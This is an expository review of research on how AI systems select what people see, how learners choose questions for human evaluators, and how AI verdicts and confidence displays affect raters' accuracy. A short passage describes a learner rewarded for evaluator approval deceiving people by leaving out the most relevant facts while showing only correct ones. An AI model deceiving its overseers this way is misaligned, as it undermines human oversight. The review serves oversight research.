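Some experimental evidence supports the short-term side of this trade-off. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, trained a policy to reveal an AI's prediction only where it was likely to improve a person's answer. In existing data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% when they always saw the AI's prediction. Accuracy rose to about 81% when the policy chose which predictions to show, on no more than about 30% of the emails.

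They then ran two studies with 545 people, comparing the policy with participants who decided for themselves when to see the AI's prediction. The policy did better on noisy photographs (80% against 77%), but there was no reliable difference on emails, where people followed advice less often when they had not asked for it. These results are not evidence about teaching, because the method assumes that a person's answer depends only on what they see in that case and not on anything they learned from earlier ones.

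Testing the long-term side of the model requires measuring what people can do after the help ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help improved performance at first, but people then did worse without it and gave up more easily. These results fit the model's account of the harm from short-sighted help. The model doesn't cover giving up, though, because its doctor makes a prediction for every patient, however hard the tests are to read.

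### When the algorithm is wrong

Noti and colleagues mostly assume that the algorithm has the true weights, the doctor's starting weights and the doctor's learning speed. They also calculate how much worse the results can get when these figures are wrong. Because the algorithm only ranks tests, a small error often leaves the ranking unchanged, and when the ranking does change, the tests that switch places are usually close in value.

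Suppose δ is 0.7 and the algorithm estimates the doctor's weight for test 1 as 0.9 when it is really 0.8. It will hide the test, even though showing it would be slightly better. The discounted total rises from 0.2525 to 0.3025. At higher levels of patience, the same mistake would not affect the choice.

A large mistake about the truth can do much more harm. If δ is 0.95 and the algorithm estimates the true weight of test 1 as 0.1 instead of 0.3, it will hide the test, and the total will be about 1.80 instead of 0.25. The mistake is also hard to discover, because the doctor who could have noticed that the test was useful never sees it. Noti and colleagues expect that a real algorithm would improve its estimates over time, but they leave that case to later work, although it is the most important one for an evaluator who is supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

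### Correlated tests

The proof that the selection need never change assumes that test results are independent, but medical tests are often correlated. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) drops this assumption. The doctor in its model estimates each missing result from the visible ones, then applies the usual weight to the estimate. A wrong weight on a test can therefore do harm even when the test is hidden.

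Suppose two tests each have a true weight of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and a doctor starts by giving both a weight of 0. The algorithm can show one test per patient. If it always shows the first, the doctor learns that test's weight but still ignores the second, and the squared error settles at 1. If it alternates, the doctor learns both weights and the squared error settles at 0.36, which comes from the part of each test that can't be predicted from the other.

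Guan and colleagues prove that the best policy eventually settles on one set of tests, usually after a period of varying them. When test results are correlated, a very patient algorithm that never varies the tests can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, although the proof relies on an extreme case in which one look at a test permanently corrects a bad mistake. In simulations with two tests, the best policy's total error was 93% of the best fixed policy's when the correlation was 0.5, and 53% when it was 0.99. The policy still performed well when the researchers gave it wrong figures for the doctor's starting weights, the learning speed or the correlation, but they did not try wrong figures for the true weights.

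Guan and colleagues ran no experiments with people, and the harm from a fixed selection depends on how people learn. A doctor who only ever sees the first test might notice that risk rises by 1.8 for each one-unit increase in its result, because the second test's result usually rises too. If the doctor gave the first test a weight of 1.8, the error would also be 0.36. Guan and colleagues exclude this kind of indirect learning, which would make the fixed selection look harmless until the doctor saw both results for the same patient. A weight of 1.8 would then count part of the second test twice.

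### Whether people learn, and forget

In all these calculations, the doctor's weights get closer to the truth with every use. This improvement requires feedback, and an evaluator who rates chatbot answers may never find out which ratings were right. Even with feedback, whether people learn this way is uncertain. *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* reports that people combine several sources of evidence nearly optimally, but that researchers know very little about how they learn the weight of each source.

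Learning speed may also depend on what the AI displays. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a person who has to learn when to act, given their own confidence and the AI's. In the worst case, the loss from learning over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of confidence levels that the person and the AI use. If the chance that action is right never falls as either confidence rises, the person needs only one cut-off in the AI's confidence for each level of their own, and the bound no longer depends on B. An AI whose confidence display meets this condition could be easier to learn from. In the model of Noti and colleagues, that would make teaching worthwhile at lower levels of patience.

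That model also leaves out forgetting. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and decays when they hand tasks to an AI. The person hands over more tasks whenever the AI outperforms them. Someone who starts out less skilled than the AI will return to working alone and keep improving if their skill overtakes the AI's before they rely on it too heavily. Otherwise they practise less and less and gradually lose their skill. A better AI makes this loss more likely, and can improve results for longer before they fall below what the person would have achieved without it.

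Both sides in this model want good performance. The damage comes from making choices based on present results, as the short-sighted algorithm does when it hides test 1. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show which outcomes are possible, and do not claim that its equations describe how people forget. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats the same trade-off as a firm's investment decision. A worker less skilled than the AI lowers today's output by taking part, but becomes more capable later.

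If the aim is accuracy with help, forgetting would probably strengthen the case for a fixed selection, since the doctor would find it harder to use tests they had not seen for a while. Forgetting would also leave the doctor less prepared to work alone.

### Simplification or manipulation

An algorithm that hides the most informative test because the doctor would misread it might be simplifying the problem or manipulating the doctor. Noti and colleagues find no formal distinction between the two, since in both cases the algorithm adapts to the person's limitations by giving them less information. They suggest that people judge such cases by the stakes. Weather apps show humidity instead of the dew point, which is a better guide to discomfort but harder to interpret, and few users would object. But a doctor might well object to an algorithm that led them to order invasive tests when more informative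 ones were available.

The problem is worse when the decision is yes or no, because an algorithm could choose facts that push the doctor's estimate over the treatment threshold, whether or not those facts improve the doctor's understanding. Noti and colleagues raise this possibility but don't model it. Telling the doctor that a test is missing, and why, would at least let them ask for it.

It also matters whether people notice that the algorithm has selected the facts they see. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare a person who takes the displayed facts at face value with one who also draws conclusions from what the algorithm left out. A selection designed for the second person can badly mislead the first, but a careful selection can still help someone who takes it at face value. In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis,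 choosing up to ten facts to suit each home gave better results than showing all 43.

Guo and Spiess assume, like Noti and colleagues, that the algorithm's designer and the person want the same thing. They point out that a designer with other aims could deceive people mainly by leaving out the most relevant facts, without misstating any. A learner rewarded for its evaluator's approval could do the same, and an evaluator who checked every fact it showed would find them all correct.

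## Experiments on the questions a learner asks

In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum reported that a promising way of training neural networks had failed because people could not answer the program's questions. They wanted a network to recognise handwritten digits. The program generated its own images and asked people to classify them. A typical image was a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. Such an image was useful for training because it lay near the boundary between the two digits, but people could not label it reliably.

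Earlier tests had not exposed the problem because Baum and Lang had used artificial networks rather than people as the teachers, and a network gives a definite answer to any input. Ordinary training on random examples had stalled at about 90% accuracy on the larger of these networks after 150 hours of computing, so a method that chose its own examples looked attractive.

### Uncertain learners and uncertain people

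Lang and Baum's program was an early example of active learning, in which the learner selects the cases that people label so that it can reach the same accuracy with fewer labels. In most early work the learner constructed its questions from scratch, as Freund, Seung and colleagues observed at the time. Researchers now more often let the learner choose from a pool of real cases. This avoids meaningless blurs, but the learner may still pick real cases that people find ambiguous.

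The simplest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*. The learner estimates a probability for each possible label and asks about the case whose label it finds hardest to predict. A common measure of this difficulty is entropy. With two possible labels it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

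which equals 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.29 bits when p is 95%. A digit classifier that uses this rule will skip a clear 7 and ask about an image that it rates as equally likely to be a 5 or a 7.

The classifier may give that rating because it has seen few sevens written in a particular style, and almost any adult can then supply the answer. But the digit may also be truly ambiguous, and then the evaluator has to guess. The entropy is the same in both cases. As training goes on, the classifier learns the unusual sevens, so ambiguous digits probably make up a growing share of its questions. The evaluator's error rate would then rise through the composition effect, with no change in skill.

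Traditional active learning ignores this problem by assuming a single annotator who is always right, never gets tired and charges the same for every answer. Herde and colleagues compare about 60 strategies that drop at least one of these assumptions. In their main example, engineers judge from diagrams how much solar power a local electricity grid could take. The engineers may disagree, have no time, or refuse a difficult question.

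A few strategies also try to account for the annotator's condition. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) matched questions to annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and found fewer labelling errors than with a method that ignored mood and fatigue. However, Mortágua simulated the annotators and programmed them to make more mistakes when tired. The result shows that this matching can reduce errors if tired annotators make more mistakes, but not how much tiredness affects real annotators.

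### The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a similar fault in a rule then popular in robotics. In their example, a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. The rule therefore has it ask whether the owner would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would eliminate half the range, but the owner can't see the difference.

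The rule is called volume removal. The robot keeps a large set of possible preferences, each a list of weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and picks the question whose answer should rule out as much of the set as possible. When there are two options, a question's score works out as

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the probability, according to the robot, that the person will pick the first option. The score is highest, at 0.5, when p is 50%. Apart from the factor of two, this is the same p(1 − p) that appeared in Liu and colleagues' mathematics for RLHF.

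Volume removal scores a question only on how unpredictable the answer is, so a question with two identical options gets the maximum score. Bıyık and colleagues prove this and conclude that the method had worked in practice only because the computer's search usually settled on some other question.

Their alternative, information gain, subtracts the person's uncertainty from the learner's:

information = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the person's preferences).

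The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the person's answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over all the preferences they might have. Bıyık and colleagues compare two questions that volume removal scores equally. In question A, the person is equally likely to pick either option whatever their preferences, so the information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In question B, half of the possible preferences make one option an almost certain choice, and the other half do the same for the other option. The information is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that a choice between two options can provide.

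Most real questions fall between these extremes. In a made-up example, people pick the speed closer to their ideal 55% of the time when the options are 4.9 and 5.1, and 95% of the time when the options are 2 and 8. Both questions split the range at 5, but the easier one provides about a hundred times as much information.

| Question | Volume removal score | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information |
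|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always a toss-up | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| B: always an obvious choice | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A question is therefore worth asking only if the learner is unsure which option the person prefers and the person clearly prefers one. Such questions become scarcer as the robot learns. Once it knows that the owner's ideal speed is between 4.5 and 5.5, any question that divides the remaining possibilities evenly offers two speeds that are about equally far from the ideal.

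The robot calculates the person's uncertainty from an assumed formula for how people choose, the same one that most reward models use, rather than measuring it. Under this formula, a choice is easy if one option is much better overall, even if the two differ in so many ways that a person would struggle to compare them. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as this formula. As a partial remedy, they allow each question to have a cost, and prove that the robot should stop asking when even the best question's cost exceeds the value of its information. They suggest that the cost could include the time a question takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen, which would be a simple way to account for the evaluator getting tired. However, their experiments used only a fixed cost and one that favoured questions in which a single feature differed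 clearly.

### Accuracy and felt ease

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules, information gain and volume removal, on simulated people. They used 100 randomly chosen sets of preferences in each of four tasks, including driving a car and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. The robot chose each question from 500,000 candidates. It learned the preferences faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, though only slightly fewer than with questions chosen at random.

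Adding an "About Equal" button reduced wrong answers further. In the simulation, a person facing two equally good options pressed it 46% of the time. These replies also gave the robot useful information, since it learned more slowly in three of the four tasks when it discarded them.

The simulations did measure accuracy, but the simulated people followed the same formula that the robot used to predict what they would find easy. This favours information gain, because its model of the person was guaranteed to be correct.

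In the study with real people, 15 participants did the driving task and a throwing task on a computer, and 12 worked with a physical robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two computer tasks, they also said less often with these questions that they could not tell the options apart.

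These measures show how easy participants found the questions. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so there were no correct answers to compare theirs with. To encourage consistency, the team had asked participants to rank the features in advance, and it could have used those rankings as a rough check. The best evidence that the answers were also better is indirect. When participants saw the behaviour learned from each set of answers in the two computer tasks, they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

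*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, quotes a participant who answered volume-removal questions and found it "tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were [asking]". It also corrects the 2019 paper, which said that choosing the most informative question at each step was guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. The later paper says that information gain has no such guarantee. It adds a proof that a robot learns at least as much from watching demonstrations and then asking questions as from the reverse order.

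The distinction between the learner's uncertainty and the person's also matters for language models. The information-gain formula implies that a reward model learns little from the nearly equal pairs that became so common in Meta's work on Llama 2, however uncertain its prediction of the result. But Bıyık and colleagues tested the formula on rewards with only a few known features, and it is much harder to estimate what a person will find difficult to judge in two pages of text.

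These experiments also did not test how the questions affect the person who answers them. Someone who gets only easy questions may stay accurate and willing to answer, or may lose practice at making the fine distinctions that a better learner will eventually need. Experiments on teaching people through the order of cases are more directly relevant.

### Robots that show what they have learned

People may also answer and teach better if they can see what the learner has already learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The teacher picked an object, and the program moved it to the correct bin. Everyone taught one round without feedback.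 In the next round, the character first moved towards the bin it predicted for the object.

The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner.

| Learner | Teachers' estimate of what it knew | Its final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Started with no preference between rules | Improved | No change |
| Started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin | No clear change | Improved |
| Could not represent shape | Improved for the shape rule | Got worse |

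When teachers saw the biased learner getting the outer ring wrong, they gave it more examples from there, which was what it needed. They did the same for the learner that could not represent shape, and gave it more examples in total before they realised that it would never learn the rule. The extra examples left it worse at the task, but the teachers understood more accurately what it could do. This understanding may matter more than the learner's performance to a supervisor who has to decide whether to use a system.

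Some of the characters also moved more slowly when they were less confident, but people did not teach them significantly better than they taught a character that always moved at the same speed.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 students and a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it predicted. They tested only the biased learner and didn't tell the students what the gaze meant. Nine students understood it, and the robot learned more from them when it gave this feedback. The other eight thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and the feedback made no difference to how well they taught. Almost nobody noticed that the head moved at different speeds.

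Since the round without feedback always came first, practice could explain some of the improvement, but it can't easily explain why one online learner improved while another got worse. People who saw the feedback first would work out how the robot learned and carry that knowledge into the round without feedback, and Huang and colleagues chose this order to prevent that. The fixed order therefore rules out a more interesting comparison, which would test for a skilling effect, a lasting improvement in unaided teaching.

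Other studies have found larger benefits. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) ran two experiments, in which 30 and 36 people taught robots by demonstration. Evaluation and feedback improved teaching efficiency by about 169% to 180% over unguided teaching. Sena and Howard argue that people teach badly partly because they see only a few of the robot's attempts and have to guess how it would behave in other situations. Teachers may then leave some situations out of their demonstrations.

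Active learning aims to reduce the number of answers a robot needs, but Habibian and colleagues point out that this also gives the teacher fewer chances to see what the robot has learned. A very efficient robot could therefore finish training with a supervisor who knows little about what it has learned. They also note that researchers usually measure people's understanding with questionnaires after the session. Agreement with a statement such as "I could tell what the robot had learned" shows that a teacher feels informed, but a test of whether the teacher can predict the robot's next mistake would be more convincing evidence of understanding.

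### Training people to answer as the algorithm assumes

Developers can also try to change how people answer to suit the algorithm, rather than adapting the questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In the game, a van loses one point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules, then compared pairs of short clips of the van's route.

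A learning algorithm has to assume how people turn such rules into choices. Many assume that people compare the total points in each clip, called the partial return. People may instead judge by regret, which is how far the van's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Suppose one van makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, while another makes three moves straight towards it. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so someone judging by partial return would choose the van with the coins. Someone judging by regret would choose the direct route, because two coins don't make up for the detour.

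Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing people's answers:

- **Showing the numbers.** Some people saw the partial return or the regret of each clip. Their answers followed the displayed measure more closely than those of a control group. There were about 40 people in each group. Developers could not do this in practice, because they would need to know the reward that they are trying to learn.
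- **Training.** Groups of ten learned to calculate one of the measures and practised with feedback. Both groups then followed their measure more closely than a control group.
- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers slightly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect in the same game. These groups had only nine people each.

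The team also trained people on the van game, then tested them on a new one in which a spaceship had to reach Earth under different scoring rules. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people, and those trained in regret did report more trouble concentrating and applying the rule. Regret training also had less room to improve answers, because untrained people already answered roughly as the regret model predicts.

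How closely people followed the assumed model was a poor guide to how useful their answers were. The team trained agents on the answers and measured how often the agents played almost perfectly. People trained in partial return followed that model more closely than the control group, but the agents that learned from their answers did worse. In the spaceship game, training in regret did not bring people's answers closer to the regret model, but the agents that learned from those answers did better. Each group had ten people, so some of this may be chance.

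Training people to agree with an algorithm may not make them more competent judges. Someone who has learned to count only the points within a clip will agree more often with an algorithm that assumes partial return, but will also approve of a van that collects coins while driving the wrong way. This training changes the standard that people apply, and whether the change is an improvement depends on the purpose of the judgment. To measure competence, a researcher needs a criterion independent of the algorithm's assumptions, such as how well the trained agent performs.

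Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most preference training for language models concerns single responses, for which the differences between these preference models largely disappear. They expect the choice of preference model to matter more when people judge long sequences of actions. For example, an evaluator who reads half of a coding agent's log could reward either what the agent has achieved so far or the quality of its decisions.

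### People who know they are training an AI

People can act differently just because they know an AI will learn from their answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Some participants knew that their responses would train an AI. The five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university.

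People changed their behaviour to teach the AI the habits they wanted it to have. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier study by the same researchers that also used the ultimatum game, found that people would give up money to make an AI fairer. Such changes in behaviour are a problem for developers who want to record how people normally behave, but may help those who want to know how people think an AI ought to behave. Since no response in the ultimatum game is objectively correct, people changed the standard they applied, not their skill.

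People who had trained the AI also continued to act differently afterwards, which *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* interprets as a sign of habit. Comparing evaluators before and after they train an AI could therefore show a real change that the learner's questions or displays did not cause. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a control group that believes it is training an AI but answers randomly chosen questions.

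Few studies follow the same evaluators over many sessions, as Moghaddam and Alipour's review also suggests. Huang and colleagues' experiments took 15 to 20 minutes, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants compared no more than about 50 pairs of clips. But professional annotators may answer a learner's questions for months. To test directly whether months of hard or easy questions change how well people judge, a study could assign some annotators to questions chosen by volume removal and others to questions chosen by information gain, then have both groups judge the same items with known answers every few weeks, without help.

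## Experiments on showing raters an AI's judgment and confidence

Developers also decide what an evaluator sees beside each question. An AI assistant might show only the sources it found, or add its verdict and a confidence score. The most detailed evidence on this choice comes from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who also tested raters from the same pool at several points in time.

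### The fact-checking task

The raters judged single sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Each of the 1,918 sentences had a reference label, the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking. The raters were crowdworkers who could search the web.

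The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The assistant's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" and the confidence was 60%.

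The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and individual raters on 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided those sentences by majority vote and the AI decided the rest. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which it measured accuracy, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

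### Evidence without a verdict

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could also help people with the cases it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which consisted of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

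Only the group that saw search results and selected evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, was reliably more accurate than the unaided group on the 280 low-confidence sentences. It scored 73.3%, against 67.3% unaided. (The paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3% in one caption, but only 67.3% fits its separate results for cases where the AI was right and wrong.)

| Shown to raters | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
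|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments gained about 15 points when the AI was right, but over-relied on it and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence helped raters less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong.

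The best display therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If the gains and losses in the table held for other cases, showing judgments would give higher accuracy than showing evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On the low-confidence sentences, it was right only 60.5% of the time. A developer who picks a display by its average accuracy with a reliable AI could pick the one that makes people worst at catching the AI's mistakes.

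The over-reliance is better supported than the benefit of showing evidence. The improvement with evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which is weak support when nine displays are each compared with the same unaided group, and evidence was not reliably better than most of the other displays. The drop in accuracy on the AI's mistakes was much clearer for raters who saw evidence, reasoning and judgments, with or without a confidence score (p < 0.001 in both cases).

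Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also over-relied on wrong verdicts, even though the score on these sentences was always low. With the verdict alone, the drop just missed statistical significance, but the difference between the two displays is too small to attribute to the score.

Paying raters for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's judgments still did worse where the AI was wrong than unaided raters offered the same bonus. The debate display avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help where the AI was right. Raters may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as any other display.

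### The third wave

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave in which unaided raters got 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, help from the AI no longer improved accuracy.

| Shown to raters | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | No reliable difference from unaided |
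| Everything, including judgments and confidence | No reliable difference from unaided | 70.0% |

By the third wave, the full display had become harmful, mainly because raters without it had improved. Raters with the full display scored between 67% and 71% in the second wave, judging by the paper's regression, and 70% in the third. The third-wave raters who saw it were presumably about as skilled as the unaided ones, so the display seems to have kept them from using some of their skill.

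The composition effect cannot explain the rise in unaided accuracy, because the set of sentences was the same. Memory can't explain much of it either, because someone who rated 28 of the 1,918 sentences in the first wave and 28 in the third would, on average, have seen fewer than one sentence twice. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice on their own task and on other teams' factuality tasks. That is plausible, although the paper describes no feedback telling raters which of their answers were right.

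Selection could produce the same rise without anyone improving. Suppose half the raters in a pool score 85% and the other half 65%, for an average of 75%. If the weaker raters stop participating until they make up a tenth of those still working, the average rises to 83%. The third wave was open to the whole pool, and nobody compared each rater's scores across waves. Raters may also have started using chatbots of their own.

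The paper gives two accuracy figures for the majority verdicts in the first wave, 80.6% and 84.7%, and one for the third wave, 85.8%, so it is unclear what kind of accuracy improved. If 84.7% is right, the majority verdicts hardly improved, and the gain came mostly from individuals making fewer scattered mistakes.

The design also can't show whether the AI caused any of the improvement. The third wave's unaided raters included both people who had used the AI before and people who hadn't, so their average can't isolate a skilling effect. The second wave came close to providing the right comparison because it kept its ten groups separate. If the team traced those people into the third wave's unaided group, it could compare those who had previously seen evidence, verdicts or nothing. The estimate would be rough because the groups were small and everyone could join an extra round of evidence-assisted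 rating in between. Later experiments measure the effect more directly by testing people without the AI after they have used it for a while.

The shifting baseline affects another of the study's main results. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and raters shown evidence judged the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided. But the assisted ratings came from that extra round, while the unaided ratings came from the first wave, when raters had less experience. In the third wave, when both groups worked over the same period, accuracy was 90.5% with assistance and 90.3% without it.

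### Looking for mistakes after seeing the answer

In the DeepMind study, the raters who had evidence did not see the AI's verdict. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to check an answer they had already seen or could ask to see. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

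In the first of two studies, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. Half of the participants had read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. They were not reliably more accurate overall (73% against 69%), but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. That benefit is promising, but it is tentative because the researchers had not planned the analysis.

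People who had read both arguments also gave worse probability estimates overall. Those who had not read them mostly trusted the AI with high confidence, and their estimates scored well because it was usually right. A manager who chose supervisors by how well their confidence matched their accuracy might therefore have preferred the group that was worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

Each of the 192 participants got one question that the AI had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the AI had given the right answer this time. In 40, participants had got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Catching contradictions is a skill, but it would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

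The second study gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each and were paid $17.50 a question. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to help them check its answer.

The list did not help. People with it got 73% right and people without it 74%. In the first of two recruitment waves, those with the list did slightly worse. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong.

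Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research turns up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 80%, and someone who finds one should lower it to 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%. In the study, it rose, so either participants gave too much weight to searches that found no problem, or what they found online was misleading.

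Participants' explanations support the first possibility. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, quotes one who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." To show that seeing the AI's answer caused the mistake, the researchers would need a large group doing the same research without it, but they had only ten such people, who were not randomly assigned. Those ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored below 60%. Seeing the answers may have moved both strong and weak participants' scores closer to the AI's own 75%.

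Recchia and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to the simple methods they tested. They also re-examined a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, with 3.6 messages against 5.8.

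This suggests that many people succeeded by answering what they already knew and copying the model on everything else. If someone knows 30% of the answers for certain and copies a model that is right on 75% of the rest, they score 82.5% without detecting a single mistake. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The message counts are only indirect evidence for this strategy, because hard questions lead to longer conversations. On a reading-comprehension task in the same experiment, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

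### What people infer from an explanation

A language model's wording also conveys confidence, often inaccurately. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared people's estimates with each model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

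They measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If people give a set of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, the gap for that set is 30 points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

People did worse than the models on both. Discrimination was between 75% and 78% for the models' internal confidence, but about 59% or 60% for people who had read the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may contribute to the problem. If evaluators choose longer, more detailed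 explanations, the model learns to produce them, and those explanations then persuade later evaluators.

In a further experiment, the models' answers began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers assigned this wording without regard to the models' internal confidence, then analysed only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

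Participants could better tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know enough to correct it, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising doubtful answers would still be useful to a supervisor who, unlike the participants, could reject them or pass them to an expert.

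### Calibrated confidence and useful confidence

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for deciding what to check. Suppose two AIs are each right on 80 of 100 cases. AI A shows 80% confidence on every case. AI B shows 95% on 70 cases and 45% on the other 30, and is right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can use only B's scores to find the cases more likely to be wrong.

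| | Accuracy if people accept every verdict | Accuracy if people judge B's 30 doubtful cases themselves and are right on 65% | The same, if they are right on 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 80% | – | – |
| AI B | 80% | 86% | 80% |

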